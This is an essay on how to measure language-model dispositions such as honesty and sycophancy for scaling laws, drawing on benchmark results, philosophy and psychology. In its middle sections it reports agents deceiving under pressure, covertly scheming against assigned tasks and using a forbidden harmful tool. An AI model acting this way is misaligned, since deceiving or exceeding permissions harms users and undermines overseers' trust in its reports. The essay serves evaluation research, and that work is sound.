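# How to Measure Behavioral Dispositions of Language Models for Scaling Laws

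## What would a scaling law for a disposition predict?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It computes these probabilities from a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Models with more parameters and more training text predict better, and the improvement follows a fairly regular curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a curve. It predicts a measured quantity, the dependent variable, from the model's size, its training data or the computation used to train it (its compute). In the best-known scaling laws, the dependent variable is loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text.

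Models also differ in their dispositions, which are lasting tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain kinds of situation. Examples are honesty and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, such as by giving in when they insist on a mistake. A propensity is the strength of a disposition, expressed as a probability or a position on a scale. Given a model's size and a fixed training recipe, a scaling law for a disposition would predict a propensity instead of loss, such as how strongly the model tends to lie, flatter or pursue a goal in stated kinds of situation. Canale (2026) notes in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that loss has a scaling law but alignment, the fit between a model's behavior and what people want from it, does not.

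### The law for loss

To compute the loss, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average over a long text. A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum before averaging; a token at one percent adds 4.6. Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws to this quantity in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Hoffmann and colleagues added a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and with training data so plentiful that it no longer limits the model, their formula reduces to

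L(N) = E + A/N^a

Here N is the number of parameters. E is the loss that would remain however large the model grew, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the avoidable part, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 training runs that they reconstructed from a published figure, and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01 and a = 0.3478. Those values give the following losses:

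| Parameters | Avoidable loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.796 | 2.613 | 7.3% |
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 2.174 | 11.4% |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 1.978 | 13.8% |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 1.889 | 15.1% |

The last column is e^(-L), the geometric mean of the probabilities. Every tenfold increase in size divides the avoidable loss by 10^0.3478, or about 2.23, so the avoidable loss falls on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Someone who knew the floor and had trained only the two smallest models could forecast the third model's avoidable loss by dividing 0.357 by 2.23.

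Even this law has to be fitted carefully. The original estimate of the floor was 1.6934, which differs from the refitted one by more than the avoidable loss of the largest model in the table. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the poor original fit to an optimizer that stopped too early and to rounded parameters. They also showed that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs, while the actual number was probably below 500. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual fitting procedure, which starts the optimizer from each of 4,500 points on a grid and keeps the best result. The slope can also differ between training regimes, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

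Still, loss is close to ideal for this purpose, and few measures of behavior have all of its advantages. It is continuous, so it changes slightly when the model improves slightly, whereas a right-or-wrong score may not change until the model passes some threshold. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that replacing accuracy with a measure based on the model's probabilities made scaling forecasts for ordinary benchmarks more accurate. Loss can also be measured in models of every size, and it is averaged over so many tokens that little sampling noise remains. It can be computed the same way for every model, without a grader or questionnaire, although the fitted constants in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* depend on how the text is split into tokens.

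### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do at full effort. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a propensity as what a model tends to do. The difference is clearest when a model has the right answer but gives a different one.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test around that case in *The MASK Benchmark*. One of their propositions concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Suppose a model gives that figure whenever someone asks neutrally, but gives a false one when the prompt describes a situation where a false figure would be useful. A test of knowledge would miss the difference, because the model's knowledge is the same in both cases. Ren and colleagues use "belief" narrowly, to mean the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it toward another, and they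 count a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie. By that standard, OpenAI's GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the examples.

That figure is a rate, the share of sampled responses that show the behavior over a stated set of prompts. Converting the rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1-p)), gives about -0.22 on a scale with no upper or lower limit. The choice between fitting a curve to the rate and fitting it to the log-odds matters most when the behavior is rare.

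A capability evaluation sorts a model's responses only by whether they succeed, while a propensity evaluation sorts them by at least one other feature, such as whether a statement matches the model's belief, and measures how much the model favors one kind of behavior over another. Many tests named after a disposition mix the two, which is most misleading when someone plots the scores against model size.

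Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and states its belief 80% of the time at every size, so its honesty is constant. If the share of correct beliefs rises from 50% in a small model to 90% in a large one, the share of true answers rises from 50% to 74%. A reader who takes truthfulness for honesty would then conclude that the model becomes more honest as it grows. But the small model is guessing, so it would score 50% at any level of honesty. If its honesty were 95%, honesty would fall to 80% in the large model, and the two scores would be the same.

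Other dispositions have the same problem. If models become more skilled while their goodwill stays constant, they appear to become more helpful. Measured harmlessness may rise or fall, because a more capable model with unchanged inclinations can do more damage when it does harm but can also hide the harm better.

Across 27 models from five families, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87) while honesty fell (-0.60). This is good evidence that accuracy can't be used as a measure of honesty, but much weaker evidence about how size affects honesty, because the models came from different developers with different training recipes. Ren and colleagues attribute the honesty scores largely to design decisions and fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a finished assistant. Fitting a scaling law for honesty would require models that differ in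 little besides size.

### Why anyone wants such a law

A scaling law for a disposition would be useful mainly for the same reason as one for loss. Large models are expensive, and developers want to know what they will get before they pay for it. Some dispositions are also dangerous to discover late. If a tendency to deceive grows with size under a given training recipe, developers need to learn this while the models are small and the recipe is cheap to change. The current debate over whether larger models are easier or harder to align relies on scattered findings that point in different directions.

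European regulation has made this question practical. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives AI companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, treats propensities as a possible source of systemic risk alongside capabilities. It defines them as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns", and lists discriminatory bias, lawlessness, collusion with other AI systems and harmful resistance to having goals changed among them. The list also includes hallucination and unreliable performance, which depend heavily on a model's knowledge and abilities, so it has the same mixture of dispositions and capabilities that distorts the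 trends.

Under the chapter, signatories evaluate propensities as well as capabilities, and they can include propensities in the definitions of their risk tiers. They also describe how the capabilities and propensities of their future models may differ from those of current ones, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier reached so far. A company can forecast capabilities using scaling laws, which the chapter's glossary defines as relationships between quantities such as size or data and a model's *performance*, but it has to forecast propensities mostly by judgment.

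### Five requirements for the dependent variable

A measure of behavior would need to meet five requirements before a curve fitted to it deserved the same kind of trust as a loss curve. They follow from what makes loss a good measure and from how tests of behavior go wrong.

1. It exists at every size and means the same thing there. The honesty score in MASK shows how easily this fails. Ren and colleagues compute it as one minus the share of lies, and a model without a consistent belief about a question cannot lie about it. A model that knew nothing would therefore score 100%. Part of the negative correlation between compute and honesty may come from this, if the smaller models had fewer beliefs to contradict.

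2. Its measurement error is small next to the trend. Four hundred independent yes-or-no responses with a true rate of 30% give a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, which would bury a trend of one point per tenfold increase in size. Sampling is only one source of error. Heineman and colleagues found that scores on a science benchmark ranged over 1.7 percentage points among the last 30 saved versions of one-billion-parameter models in training. Across 30 benchmarks, those with more of this wobble in the target model also had larger errors in their scaling forecasts (a correlation of 0.65).

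3. An analyst can separate it from capability. If the score moves whenever knowledge or skill moves, the curve may be an ordinary capability curve under another name. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, count this among the common faults of current propensity tests, and point out that it arises whenever the test situations vary in difficulty.

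4. It predicts behavior outside the test. A perfectly smooth curve through answers to a questionnaire is of little use if the answers have no bearing on what the model does at work. The EU chapter calls this external validity, and there is some encouraging evidence that a propensity measure can have it: Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated propensities such as risk aversion on one benchmark and used them to predict results on tasks they had held out. They had pushed the models toward particular propensities with prompts, however, which is an easier case than a tendency left by training.

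5. It survives harmless changes of procedure. Rewording a question without changing its sense, reordering the answer options or swapping one competent grader for another should leave the estimate about where it was. If it doesn't, the slope belongs partly to the test. Many current scores also shift with the mix of situations in the test set, which is a harder problem, because no mix is obviously the right one.

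These requirements can conflict. Dropping every question a model cannot answer is the obvious way to separate honesty from knowledge, but it leaves a small model with fewer and easier questions than a large one, so their scores no longer measure the same thing. Likewise, repeating a single prompt thousands of times gives a very precise score, but that score may be useless because the model may behave quite differently in other situations.

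## What single number can describe behavior that changes with the situation?

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, so philosophers have tried to define dispositions by what a thing would do in circumstances that may never arise. They began with a yes-or-no definition, but some later used the proportion of circumstances in which the thing would show the behavior. Most propensity scores for language models are also proportions. Proportions are problematic because someone has to choose which circumstances to count.

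### From one conditional to a proportion

The simple conditional analysis runs as follows:

x is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if x would do M if C came about.

On this view a fragile thing is one that would break if struck. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) rejects this analysis and credits the refutation to the philosopher C. B. Martin. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a machine that makes it live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct if touched, so it counts as live by the definition even though it is dead. If the machine works in reverse, a live wire counts as dead. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as it was tested. In his example, a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass resolves to cast a protective spell the instant anyone strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but it is an exact duplicate of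 other glasses from the same production line. Those are fragile, so Lewis concludes that this one is too.

A mask stops a disposition from showing without removing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), packing material around a glass keeps a blow from breaking it, but the glass is still fragile.

AI products contain close relatives of both. A filter that deletes false statements before the user sees them is packing material: the user meets no lies, but the model underneath is as prone to lying as before. A company that swapped in a more careful model whenever it noticed a tester would be playing the sorcerer. (Evaluation awareness, a model's own ability to recognize a test, is a different matter, because there the change comes from the model itself.)

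Lewis repairs the analysis by looking for an intrinsic property of the thing that, if the thing kept it, would join with C to cause M. This handles the sorcerer but not the packing, since a packed glass keeps its structure and still survives the blow. For a language model, the obvious candidate for this property is its parameters. A tester who wants to measure the disposition of the model rather than the product around it should therefore hold the parameters fixed and also remove the filters. Some philosophers would resist this argument because they hold that a glass isn't disposed to break when struck while it is packed.

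A deeper problem is that a conditional is either true or false, while one glass can be more fragile than another. *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) counts this among five further problems for conditional analyses. Another is the Achilles' heel. The paper imagines a sturdy concrete block that withstands almost anything but breaks if it lands on one particular corner at exactly the right angle and force. It is true that the block would break if dropped that way, but nobody would call it fragile. Similarly, a crystal glass that would survive one odd kind of fall would still be fragile.

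They propose that x is disposed to do M in C if and only if x would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is one fully specific way C could happen, such as a drop from one meter onto a surface of a certain hardness. The block breaks in too few C-cases to be fragile, while the crystal glass breaks in more than enough. "More fragile" then means "breaks in a larger proportion of C-cases".

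Language models need one adjustment. They usually sample their responses, so the same model in the same situation may lie on one run and not on the next, and each situation has a probability where the glass has a yes or a no. Let p_i be the probability that the model would show the behavior if situation i arose, whether or not it ever does. This is a counterfactual propensity, and the list of all the p_i is the model's situation profile. The strength of the disposition is then a weighted average:

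S = w_1·p_1 + w_2·p_2 + ... + w_n·p_n

The weights w_i add up to 1. Everything difficult about the proposal is now in the choice of situations and weights.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even "a larger proportion" of cases has no obvious meaning, because there are infinitely many cases and some might count for more if they are closer to the actual world or if the conversation makes them relevant. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, asks what a suitable proportion is supposed to be suitable *for*. A typical fragile object, whose fragility stays the same throughout, might break in 70% of the cases where someone drops it but in fewer than 1% of all situations, because in most situations it sits safely in a cupboard.

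GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases on the MASK benchmark, which uses prompts that make a lie useful. Its rate over all the conversations people have with it would presumably be far lower. Both figures could be correct, because they cover different situations. In everyday talk, context settles which situations a speaker means, but a scaling law has no such context, so whoever fits one has to state the set of situations and use the same set at every model size.

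### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists argued about this for decades in the person-situation debate. A trait such as honesty or extraversion was supposed to produce similar behavior in different settings. Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* recounts that Walter Mischel reviewed the studies testing this in 1968 and found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4 between behavior in one situation and behavior in another. The most talkative people at a party, for example, are often not the most talkative in a seminar. Many psychologists concluded that traits did not exist.

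One reply was to average behavior over many situations. If behavior in any two situations correlates at 0.3, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation between averages over two separate sets of k situations as 0.3k/(1 + 0.3(k - 1)). That is 0.81 for ten situations and 0.90 for twenty. So a long enough test ranks people reliably, and a long enough benchmark does the same for models, even though neither predicts much about what one person or model will do in a given situation.

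Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, objected that averaging behavior across situations discards real differences between people. They proposed that people have stable if-then profiles. For example, one child lashes out if an adult gives a warning, another if a peer makes a friendly approach. Their evidence came from a summer camp where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for six weeks, averaging 167 hours per child, and recorded their behavior in five situations, such as teasing by a peer or praise from an adult. The researchers then compared each child's behavior with the norm for that situation, which removes the effect the situation has on everyone.

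Profiles from the two halves of the data correlated on average at 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. If traits were simply overall levels, the remaining ups and downs would be noise and the two halves would not match. All four averages differ significantly from zero, though the last is weak, and even after 167 hours the profiles contained a good deal of noise. The choice of situations mattered too. Mischel and Shoda chose theirs by asking children and staff to describe campers and noting which circumstances they mentioned. They warn that behavior may not vary meaningfully across situations that matter only to the researcher.

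Fleeson proposes reconciling situationists and trait theorists by treating a trait as a distribution of momentary behaviors. Participants rated their own behavior several times a day for weeks, and a typical person varied more from one moment to the next than people's averages differed from each other. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites consistent figures, with only 18% to 33% of the variance in momentary behavior on the five main personality traits lying between people. Yet people's averages for one week correlated with their averages for another at around 0.9, so the trait theorists were right about averages even though the situationists were right about single moments.

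The second half of that settlement applies to language models only with care. One week of a person's life probably resembles the next partly because the person keeps the same job, family and habits, and so meets much the same mix of situations. A model's mix can change overnight, for example from answering homework questions to running a company's accounts. But a researcher can put a model in the same situation thousands of times, without the model remembering earlier runs, and so measure its profile far more precisely than a child's.

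### Two models with the same average

Suppose a test has ten situations. Model A lies in 10% of runs in each of them. Model B always lies in one situation and never in the other nine. If the situations are weighted equally, both models score 10%.

If B's bad situation grows to half of all use, A's rate stays at 10% and B's rises to 50%, even though neither model has changed. B is like the concrete block with the weak corner, while A is more like an object with a small chance of breaking however it falls. Testing only five of the ten situations, picked at random, could also mislead, because B would score 0% half the time and 20% the other half.

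The consequences for a scaling law are worse than a wrong forecast for one model. In a family of three models, the smallest might behave like A, the largest like B, and the middle one somewhere between the two.

| Model | Lies in the bad situation | Lies in each of the other nine | Average, equal weights | Average, bad situation half of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
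| Medium | 40% | 6.7% | 10% | 23.3% |
| Large | 100% | 0% | 10% | 50% |

One analyst would report that dishonesty does not depend on model size, while another, who weighted the situations in the same transcripts differently, would report that it rises steeply with size. More data would not settle the disagreement, because each average is correct for the weights used.

### How far situations move language models

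Real models are not all like A, so this problem matters in practice. The clearest evidence comes from *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,532 pairs of tasks for AI agents in 28 professional settings. Both versions of a task share the same facts, files and tools, but one is neutral and the other adds an inducement to deceive: pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to get away with it, or a conflict between goals. In one pressure case, an editor warns that missing the deadline may lead to replacement. The agent can see the facts in both versions, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for a false report.

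All nine models deceived more with the inducement, in all three families of tasks. The jump was largest in long tasks with several rounds of updates, where it averaged 55.7 percentage points. Four of the nine show how uneven it was:

| Model, long tasks | Neutral | With inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 50.5% | 98.5% |
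| Claude Opus 5 | 58.3% | 83.3% |

Grok 4.5 looks far more honest than Claude Opus 5 in the neutral version of the tasks and clearly less honest in the version with an inducement. If we average the two versions, the model that looks more honest depends on how we weight them. On these figures, Grok has the lower average dishonesty as long as fewer than about 77% of the tasks contain an inducement.

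The two DeepSeek models are the closest the table comes to a comparison by scale, since V4-Pro is the stronger tier of the same generation. In neutral long tasks, V4-Pro deceives less than half as often as V4-Flash, but the difference disappears when an inducement is added. In coding tasks with an inducement, V4-Pro's rate is again about half of V4-Flash's (21.9% against 43.5%), but in neutral tool-use tasks it is slightly higher (23.8% against 19.1%). Two models are too few to establish a curve, and the difference in the long tasks may disappear only because both models are close to the maximum rate. Still, a line drawn between the two models could fall steeply or rise slightly, depending on which tasks were chosen.

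A language model judged the transcripts. Human annotators agreed with the judgments on 97% of a sample of 100, so grading error can't explain gaps this large.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) covered more kinds of behavior but had less control over the circumstances. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, many with several turns, in which good behavior has a downside. For example, a user might claim experience at a startup accelerator and insist that a flawed business plan is sound. Another model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 against written criteria, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass. On 50 scenarios that people also rated, the model's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.84.

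Pass rates ranged from 42.8% for Mistral Large 3 to 90.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Scores also varied widely within models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.88 on safety scenarios and 4.03 on robustness, which covers jailbreaks and similar attacks. Mistral Large 3 averaged 3.84 on accepting human oversight but only 2.39 on not manipulating users. These gaps do not show the effect of pressure itself, because the scenarios have no matching neutral versions. Privacy and sycophancy scenarios, for example, differ in both the behavior they test and their circumstances.

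This study also contains the best argument for a single number. Models that did well on one of the 37 behaviors tended to do well on the others, and one statistical component accounted for 60.2% of the variation between models, compared with 7.8% for the next. That would make an overall score a fair guide to which of two models is generally better behaved. It is less useful as a dependent variable, because the component correlates at 0.72 with a general index of capability (for the 19 models that had both), so about half of its variance could reflect capability. Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that 24 models are few for a structure of 37 behaviors.

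The overall pass rate also weights each category by its number of scenarios, and nobody chose those numbers to serve as weights. The benchmark has 239 scenarios about manipulation and 75 about robustness, so manipulation counts more than three times as much. With those weights, the pass rate rises with size among four Qwen3 models (52.7% at 14 billion parameters, then 53.1%, 56.9%, and 65.6% at 235 billion). Mistral's small, medium and large models score 44.6%, 49.1% and 42.8%, which shows no trend with size. The models within each family differ in more than size, so neither pattern is strong evidence about the effect of size.

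Some features of a situation matter much more than others. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair et al., 2026) studied scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that conflicts with the assigned task. Without a long-term goal or any pressure, agents schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure alone added 2 to 8.5 percentage points. A long-term goal raised the rates to between 74% and 81%. In that condition, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B were about two points apart despite a fourfold difference in size, so here the situation affected the score far more than size did.

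The rates themselves are less trustworthy than the contrast between them. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it during construction, which pushes every rate upward. Their automatic detector is also a concern. They report that it found 100% of the scheming in a human-labeled sample, with accuracy and precision both at 83.03%. Those three figures can only occur together if the detector flagged every run in the sample, so the check gives no evidence that the detector can recognize a run without scheming.

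Deception rates also vary between stages of software work. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) reports its highest rates in system design, at 64.8% for active deception and 69.8% for passive deception. Results under neutral, reward and pressure conditions varied widely between models.

However, incentives don't always change what a model does. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) added an explicit motive for deception to reasoning questions. The motive consistently pushed a score for deceptive intention toward fabrication, but a separate score for deceptive behavior rose only slightly in Gemma 2 9B and did not change consistently in GPT-4o. Whether a deception score changes with the situation can therefore depend on whether it measures intention or behavior.

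### Four ways to summarize a profile

The weighted mean is the usual choice and the easiest to fit. It needs a list of situations and a weight for each, both kept fixed across model sizes. If the weights came from each model's own usage, the slope would mix changes in the model with changes in its users, because people use small and large models for different things. Situations can also be weighted by harm, so that a lie about medication counts for more than a lie about a film, but the result is then closer to an expected harm than to a propensity. A mean also requires some agreement on what counts as a separate situation, since ten trivial rewordings of one request should not count for more than nine situations that really differ.

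A safety team may be more interested in the worst case, which is 10% for model A and 100% for model B however the situations are weighted. Measuring it requires an equally thorough search at every model size, because adding situations can raise the maximum but never lower it. It also requires many runs per situation. With 20 runs in each of ten situations, model A's highest observed rate would average about 21%, although its true rate is 10% everywhere, because the maximum comes from whichever situation had the unluckiest sample. If a laboratory tested its larger models in more situations, it could find a rising worst case in a family whose behavior had not changed.

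A threshold asks how much pressure it takes before the behavior appears in half of the runs. Toxicologists describe poisons in the same way, by the dose that kills half of the animals. The usual curve is

p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-k(x - x50)))

where x is the level of pressure, x50 the threshold and k the steepness. Its attraction is that it can separate models that look alike when nothing is pushing them. With k = 1, a model with a threshold of 4 misbehaves in 1.8% of runs at zero pressure and a model with a threshold of 8 in 0.03%. Telling those two rates apart would take thousands of runs, whereas at a pressure of 6 the same models are at 88% and 12%.

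The closest existing data come from Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*. An agent has two tools that could each finish its task, and the instructions warn it not to use one of them because it is harmful. The permitted tool keeps returning errors while messages raise the pressure in twelve steps, for example by shortening the time or cutting the resources. In all four models examined most closely, misuse was more common under high pressure than under none, but the rate of increase differed between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's misuse rate reached 79.0%. Sehwag and colleagues found little relation between general capability and the propensity for misuse, in contrast to the correlation in Petrova and Burden's data.

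Those curves look like dose-response curves, but they don't give valid thresholds as they stand. A run ends at the first use of the harmful tool and otherwise continues with its whole history, so the share of runs that have ended can only rise. If a model were unaffected by pressure and had a constant 6% chance of choosing the harmful tool at each step, 52% of its runs (1 - 0.94^12) would have ended after twelve steps, and it would appear to have a threshold at step twelve. Computing the chance separately for each step helps only partly, because the runs still going at step ten come mostly from scenarios where the model was least likely to choose the harmful tool. Starting a fresh run at each level of pressure would avoid both problems.

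The threshold, the level of pressure at which a behavior reaches 50%, can be compared across models only if the scale of pressure means the same thing for each of them. Nobody knows whether the fifth step of financial pressure equals the fifth step of time pressure, and a small model's behavior may stay the same under a threat only because the model doesn't understand the threat. The behavior also has to cross 50% within the range tested. In DecepEval's long tasks, Claude Opus 5 was above 50% without any inducement and GPT 5.6-Sol was still at 47.8% with one, so those two levels alone can't locate a threshold for either model.

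With the full profile, which records the rate in each situation, an analyst can later take the maximum or compute a mean with any weights, including weights for a use that did not exist at the time of the test. But this requires a precise estimate for every situation. At a true rate of 10%, 400 runs per situation give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so ten situations and five model sizes require 20,000 runs. Before fitting anything, the analyst should also repeat the measurement with fresh prompts for the same situations and check whether the two profiles are similar, much as Mischel and Shoda compared profiles from the two halves of their summer of observations.

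A profile gives one curve per situation, and comparing the curves shows whether a single number would have been enough. If behavior changes by the same amount with model size in every situation, the curves are parallel, and the choice of weights affects only the level of the weighted mean, not its slope. If the curves diverge or cross, as results from the two DeepSeek models suggest they might, the slope of the mean depends on the weights, and a scaling law for the mean holds only for the chosen mix of situations.

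## Should a curve be fitted to rates, log-odds or extreme cases?

After estimating a propensity for each situation and model size, an analyst still has to choose what to plot on the vertical axis. A rate is the easiest to read, but it must stay between 0 and 1, and power laws have no such limits. Log-odds remove the limits but become very noisy when the behavior is rare. If a single failure would be a disaster, both may be the wrong choice, because the worst prompt matters more than the average one.

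### Why a rate cannot follow a power law throughout

Suppose five models, each ten times larger than the last, lie in 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% and 50% of runs.

| Parameters | Rate | Rise in points | Log-odds | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2% | | -3.89 | |
| 1 billion | 5% | 3 | -2.94 | 0.95 |
| 10 billion | 12% | 7 | -1.99 | 0.95 |
| 100 billion | 27% | 15 | -0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 trillion | 50% | 23 | 0 | 0.99 |

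On a plot of the rates, lying seems to accelerate. A power law would multiply the rate by the same factor at each step in model size. The rate rises by a factor of 2.5 between the two smallest models, so a power law predicts 12.5% for the third, which is very close to the actual rate. It then predicts 31% and 78% for the next two models, and an impossible 195% for a model of 10 trillion parameters.

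The log-odds lie almost on a straight line, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the odds, p/(1-p), by about 2.6. Odds have no upper limit, so they can follow a power law indefinitely. When the behavior is rare, the odds nearly equal the rate, which is why the power law for the rate worked at first. Extending the line gives a rate of about 73% for the 10-trillion-parameter model.

I chose those numbers to make the line straight, and real data need not cooperate.

 

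The best evidence on the shape of the curve comes from tests of capability. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that a sigmoid fitted the share of solved problems more stably than a power law. A sigmoid is the S-shaped curve that a straight line in log-odds becomes when plotted as a rate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a similar S-curve with a straight line fitted directly to the scores. Both matched the data well inside the fitted range, but which one predicted better beyond it varied between training runs and benchmarks.

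Three measurements in the middle of the range can't show whether rates follow a straight line or an S-curve. For example, log-odds of -1, 0 and 1 correspond to rates of 27%, 50% and 73%, which also lie on a straight line. Two steps later, the straight line reaches 119% and the S-curve 95%. A transformation doesn't guarantee a simple trend either. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases.

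A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so *Universal scaling law* (2026) replaces the ordinary log-odds of accuracy with ln((accuracy - a)/(1 - accuracy)), where a is the floor, the accuracy expected from guessing. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) also lets the curve stay flat until some size and level off below 100%. Subtracting a floor often fails for dispositions. On a question with one harmful and one harmless option, a guessing model picks the harmful one half the time. A well-behaved model picks it less often, which makes the number inside the logarithm negative. The analyst needs some other evidence that the small models understand the question.

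### Sampling error and zero counts

With n independent samples and a true rate p, the standard error of the rate is sqrt(p(1-p)/n). A small change in the rate changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1-p)) times as much, so

standard error of the log-odds ≈ 1/sqrt(n·p·(1-p))

With 200 samples, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.51 at a rate of 2% and 0.14 at a rate of 50%. Estimating the log-odds as precisely at 2% as at 50% would take about 2,550 samples.

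This is awkward for forecasting, because the cheap models are often the ones that rarely show the behavior. Suppose someone tests only the two smallest models in the example, with 200 samples each, and extends the line to the largest. The forecast is 47%, close to the true 50%, but its standard error is 2.0 on the log-odds scale. One standard error either way covers everything from 11% to 87%. Data from all five models would give a slope of 0.98 with a standard error of 0.08, provided that the fit weights each point by its precision. The 50% point should then count about 13 times as much as the 2% point, whereas an ordinary least-squares fit counts them equally. (The choice of prompts adds an error of its own, which these formulas leave out.)

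A count of zero has no finite log-odds. Zero counts are also common. For example, a model with a true rate of 0.5% has a 37% chance of never showing the behavior in 200 samples. Most of the methods analysts use to handle zero counts distort the slope.

Dropping the zeros inflates the estimated rate. In the same example, the remaining tests would average 0.79% instead of 0.5%, which makes small models look worse than they are. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) left out runs less than five points above chance because their variance disturbed the fit, and still predicted accuracy to within three points on average for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger. Leaving out low scores is sensible for accuracy, but with a rare disposition it could remove most of the data.

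Another habit is to add half a count to both outcomes before computing the log-odds. Zero out of 200 then becomes -6.0 and zero out of 2,000 becomes -8.3, so a laboratory that took more samples from one model would see a drop caused by the sample size, not the model. Replacing zeros with a tiny fixed probability, such as one in a million (log-odds of -13.8), is just as arbitrary.

It is better to fit the curve to the counts themselves. Any candidate curve predicts a rate p for each model, and the chance of never seeing the behavior in n samples is then (1-p)^n. With 200 samples, that chance is 1.8% if the rate is 2%, 82% if it is 0.1% and 98% if it is 0.01%. So a count of zero is strong evidence against a rate of 2% but hardly distinguishes 0.1% from 0.01%, and a fit to the counts weighs it accordingly. On a plot, zero out of 200 is best shown as an upper limit, about 1.5% at 95% confidence.

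### Averaging before or after the transformation

Averaging rates across prompts and then converting to log-odds gives a different result from converting first and then averaging. If one prompt produces a lie in 1% of runs and another in 50%, their average rate is 25.5%, which has log-odds of -1.07. Their individual log-odds are -4.60 and 0, which average -2.30, equivalent to a rate of 9%.

Averaging rates before converting them to log-odds also affects the slope. If a larger model raises both prompts by exactly 1 on the log-odds scale, from 1% and 50% to 2.7% and 73.1%, the log-odds of the average rate rise by only 0.58. An average over very unequal prompts can therefore have a flatter curve than any of the individual prompts. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a related effect in repeated attempts at benchmark questions. The failure rate on a single question falls exponentially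 with the number of attempts, but the failure rate on the whole benchmark follows a power law because some of its questions are extremely hard.

The average rate is the right quantity for predicting how often a behavior will occur under a stated mix of prompts. The average log-odds describes how far a typical prompt moves, but it gives great weight to prompts whose rates barely change. A fall from one in a million to one in a billion on one prompt lowers the average log-odds about as much as a fall from 50% to 0.1% on another. Fitting each prompt's log-odds separately, with a common slope, partly avoids this problem, and models with latent traits extend this approach.

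### Do sudden jumps come from the metric?

On some tasks, small models score near zero while a larger one suddenly does well. Researchers call such skills emergent abilities. If deception could emerge in the same way, tests on small models would not predict it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. If the loss on each token falls smoothly with model size, the probability of getting one token right, e^(-loss), rises smoothly too. But a test that requires an exact answer of L tokens measures roughly that probability raised to the power L. If the chance of getting each digit right rises through 30%, 50%, 70%, 85% and 95%, the chance of getting all five digits right rises through 0.2%, 3%, 17%, 44% and 77%. The expected number of wrong digits falls from 3.5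 to 0.25 with no comparable jump. The smallest model would usually score zero on a test with 100 questions, where the lowest nonzero score is 1%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement instead of jumps. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade.

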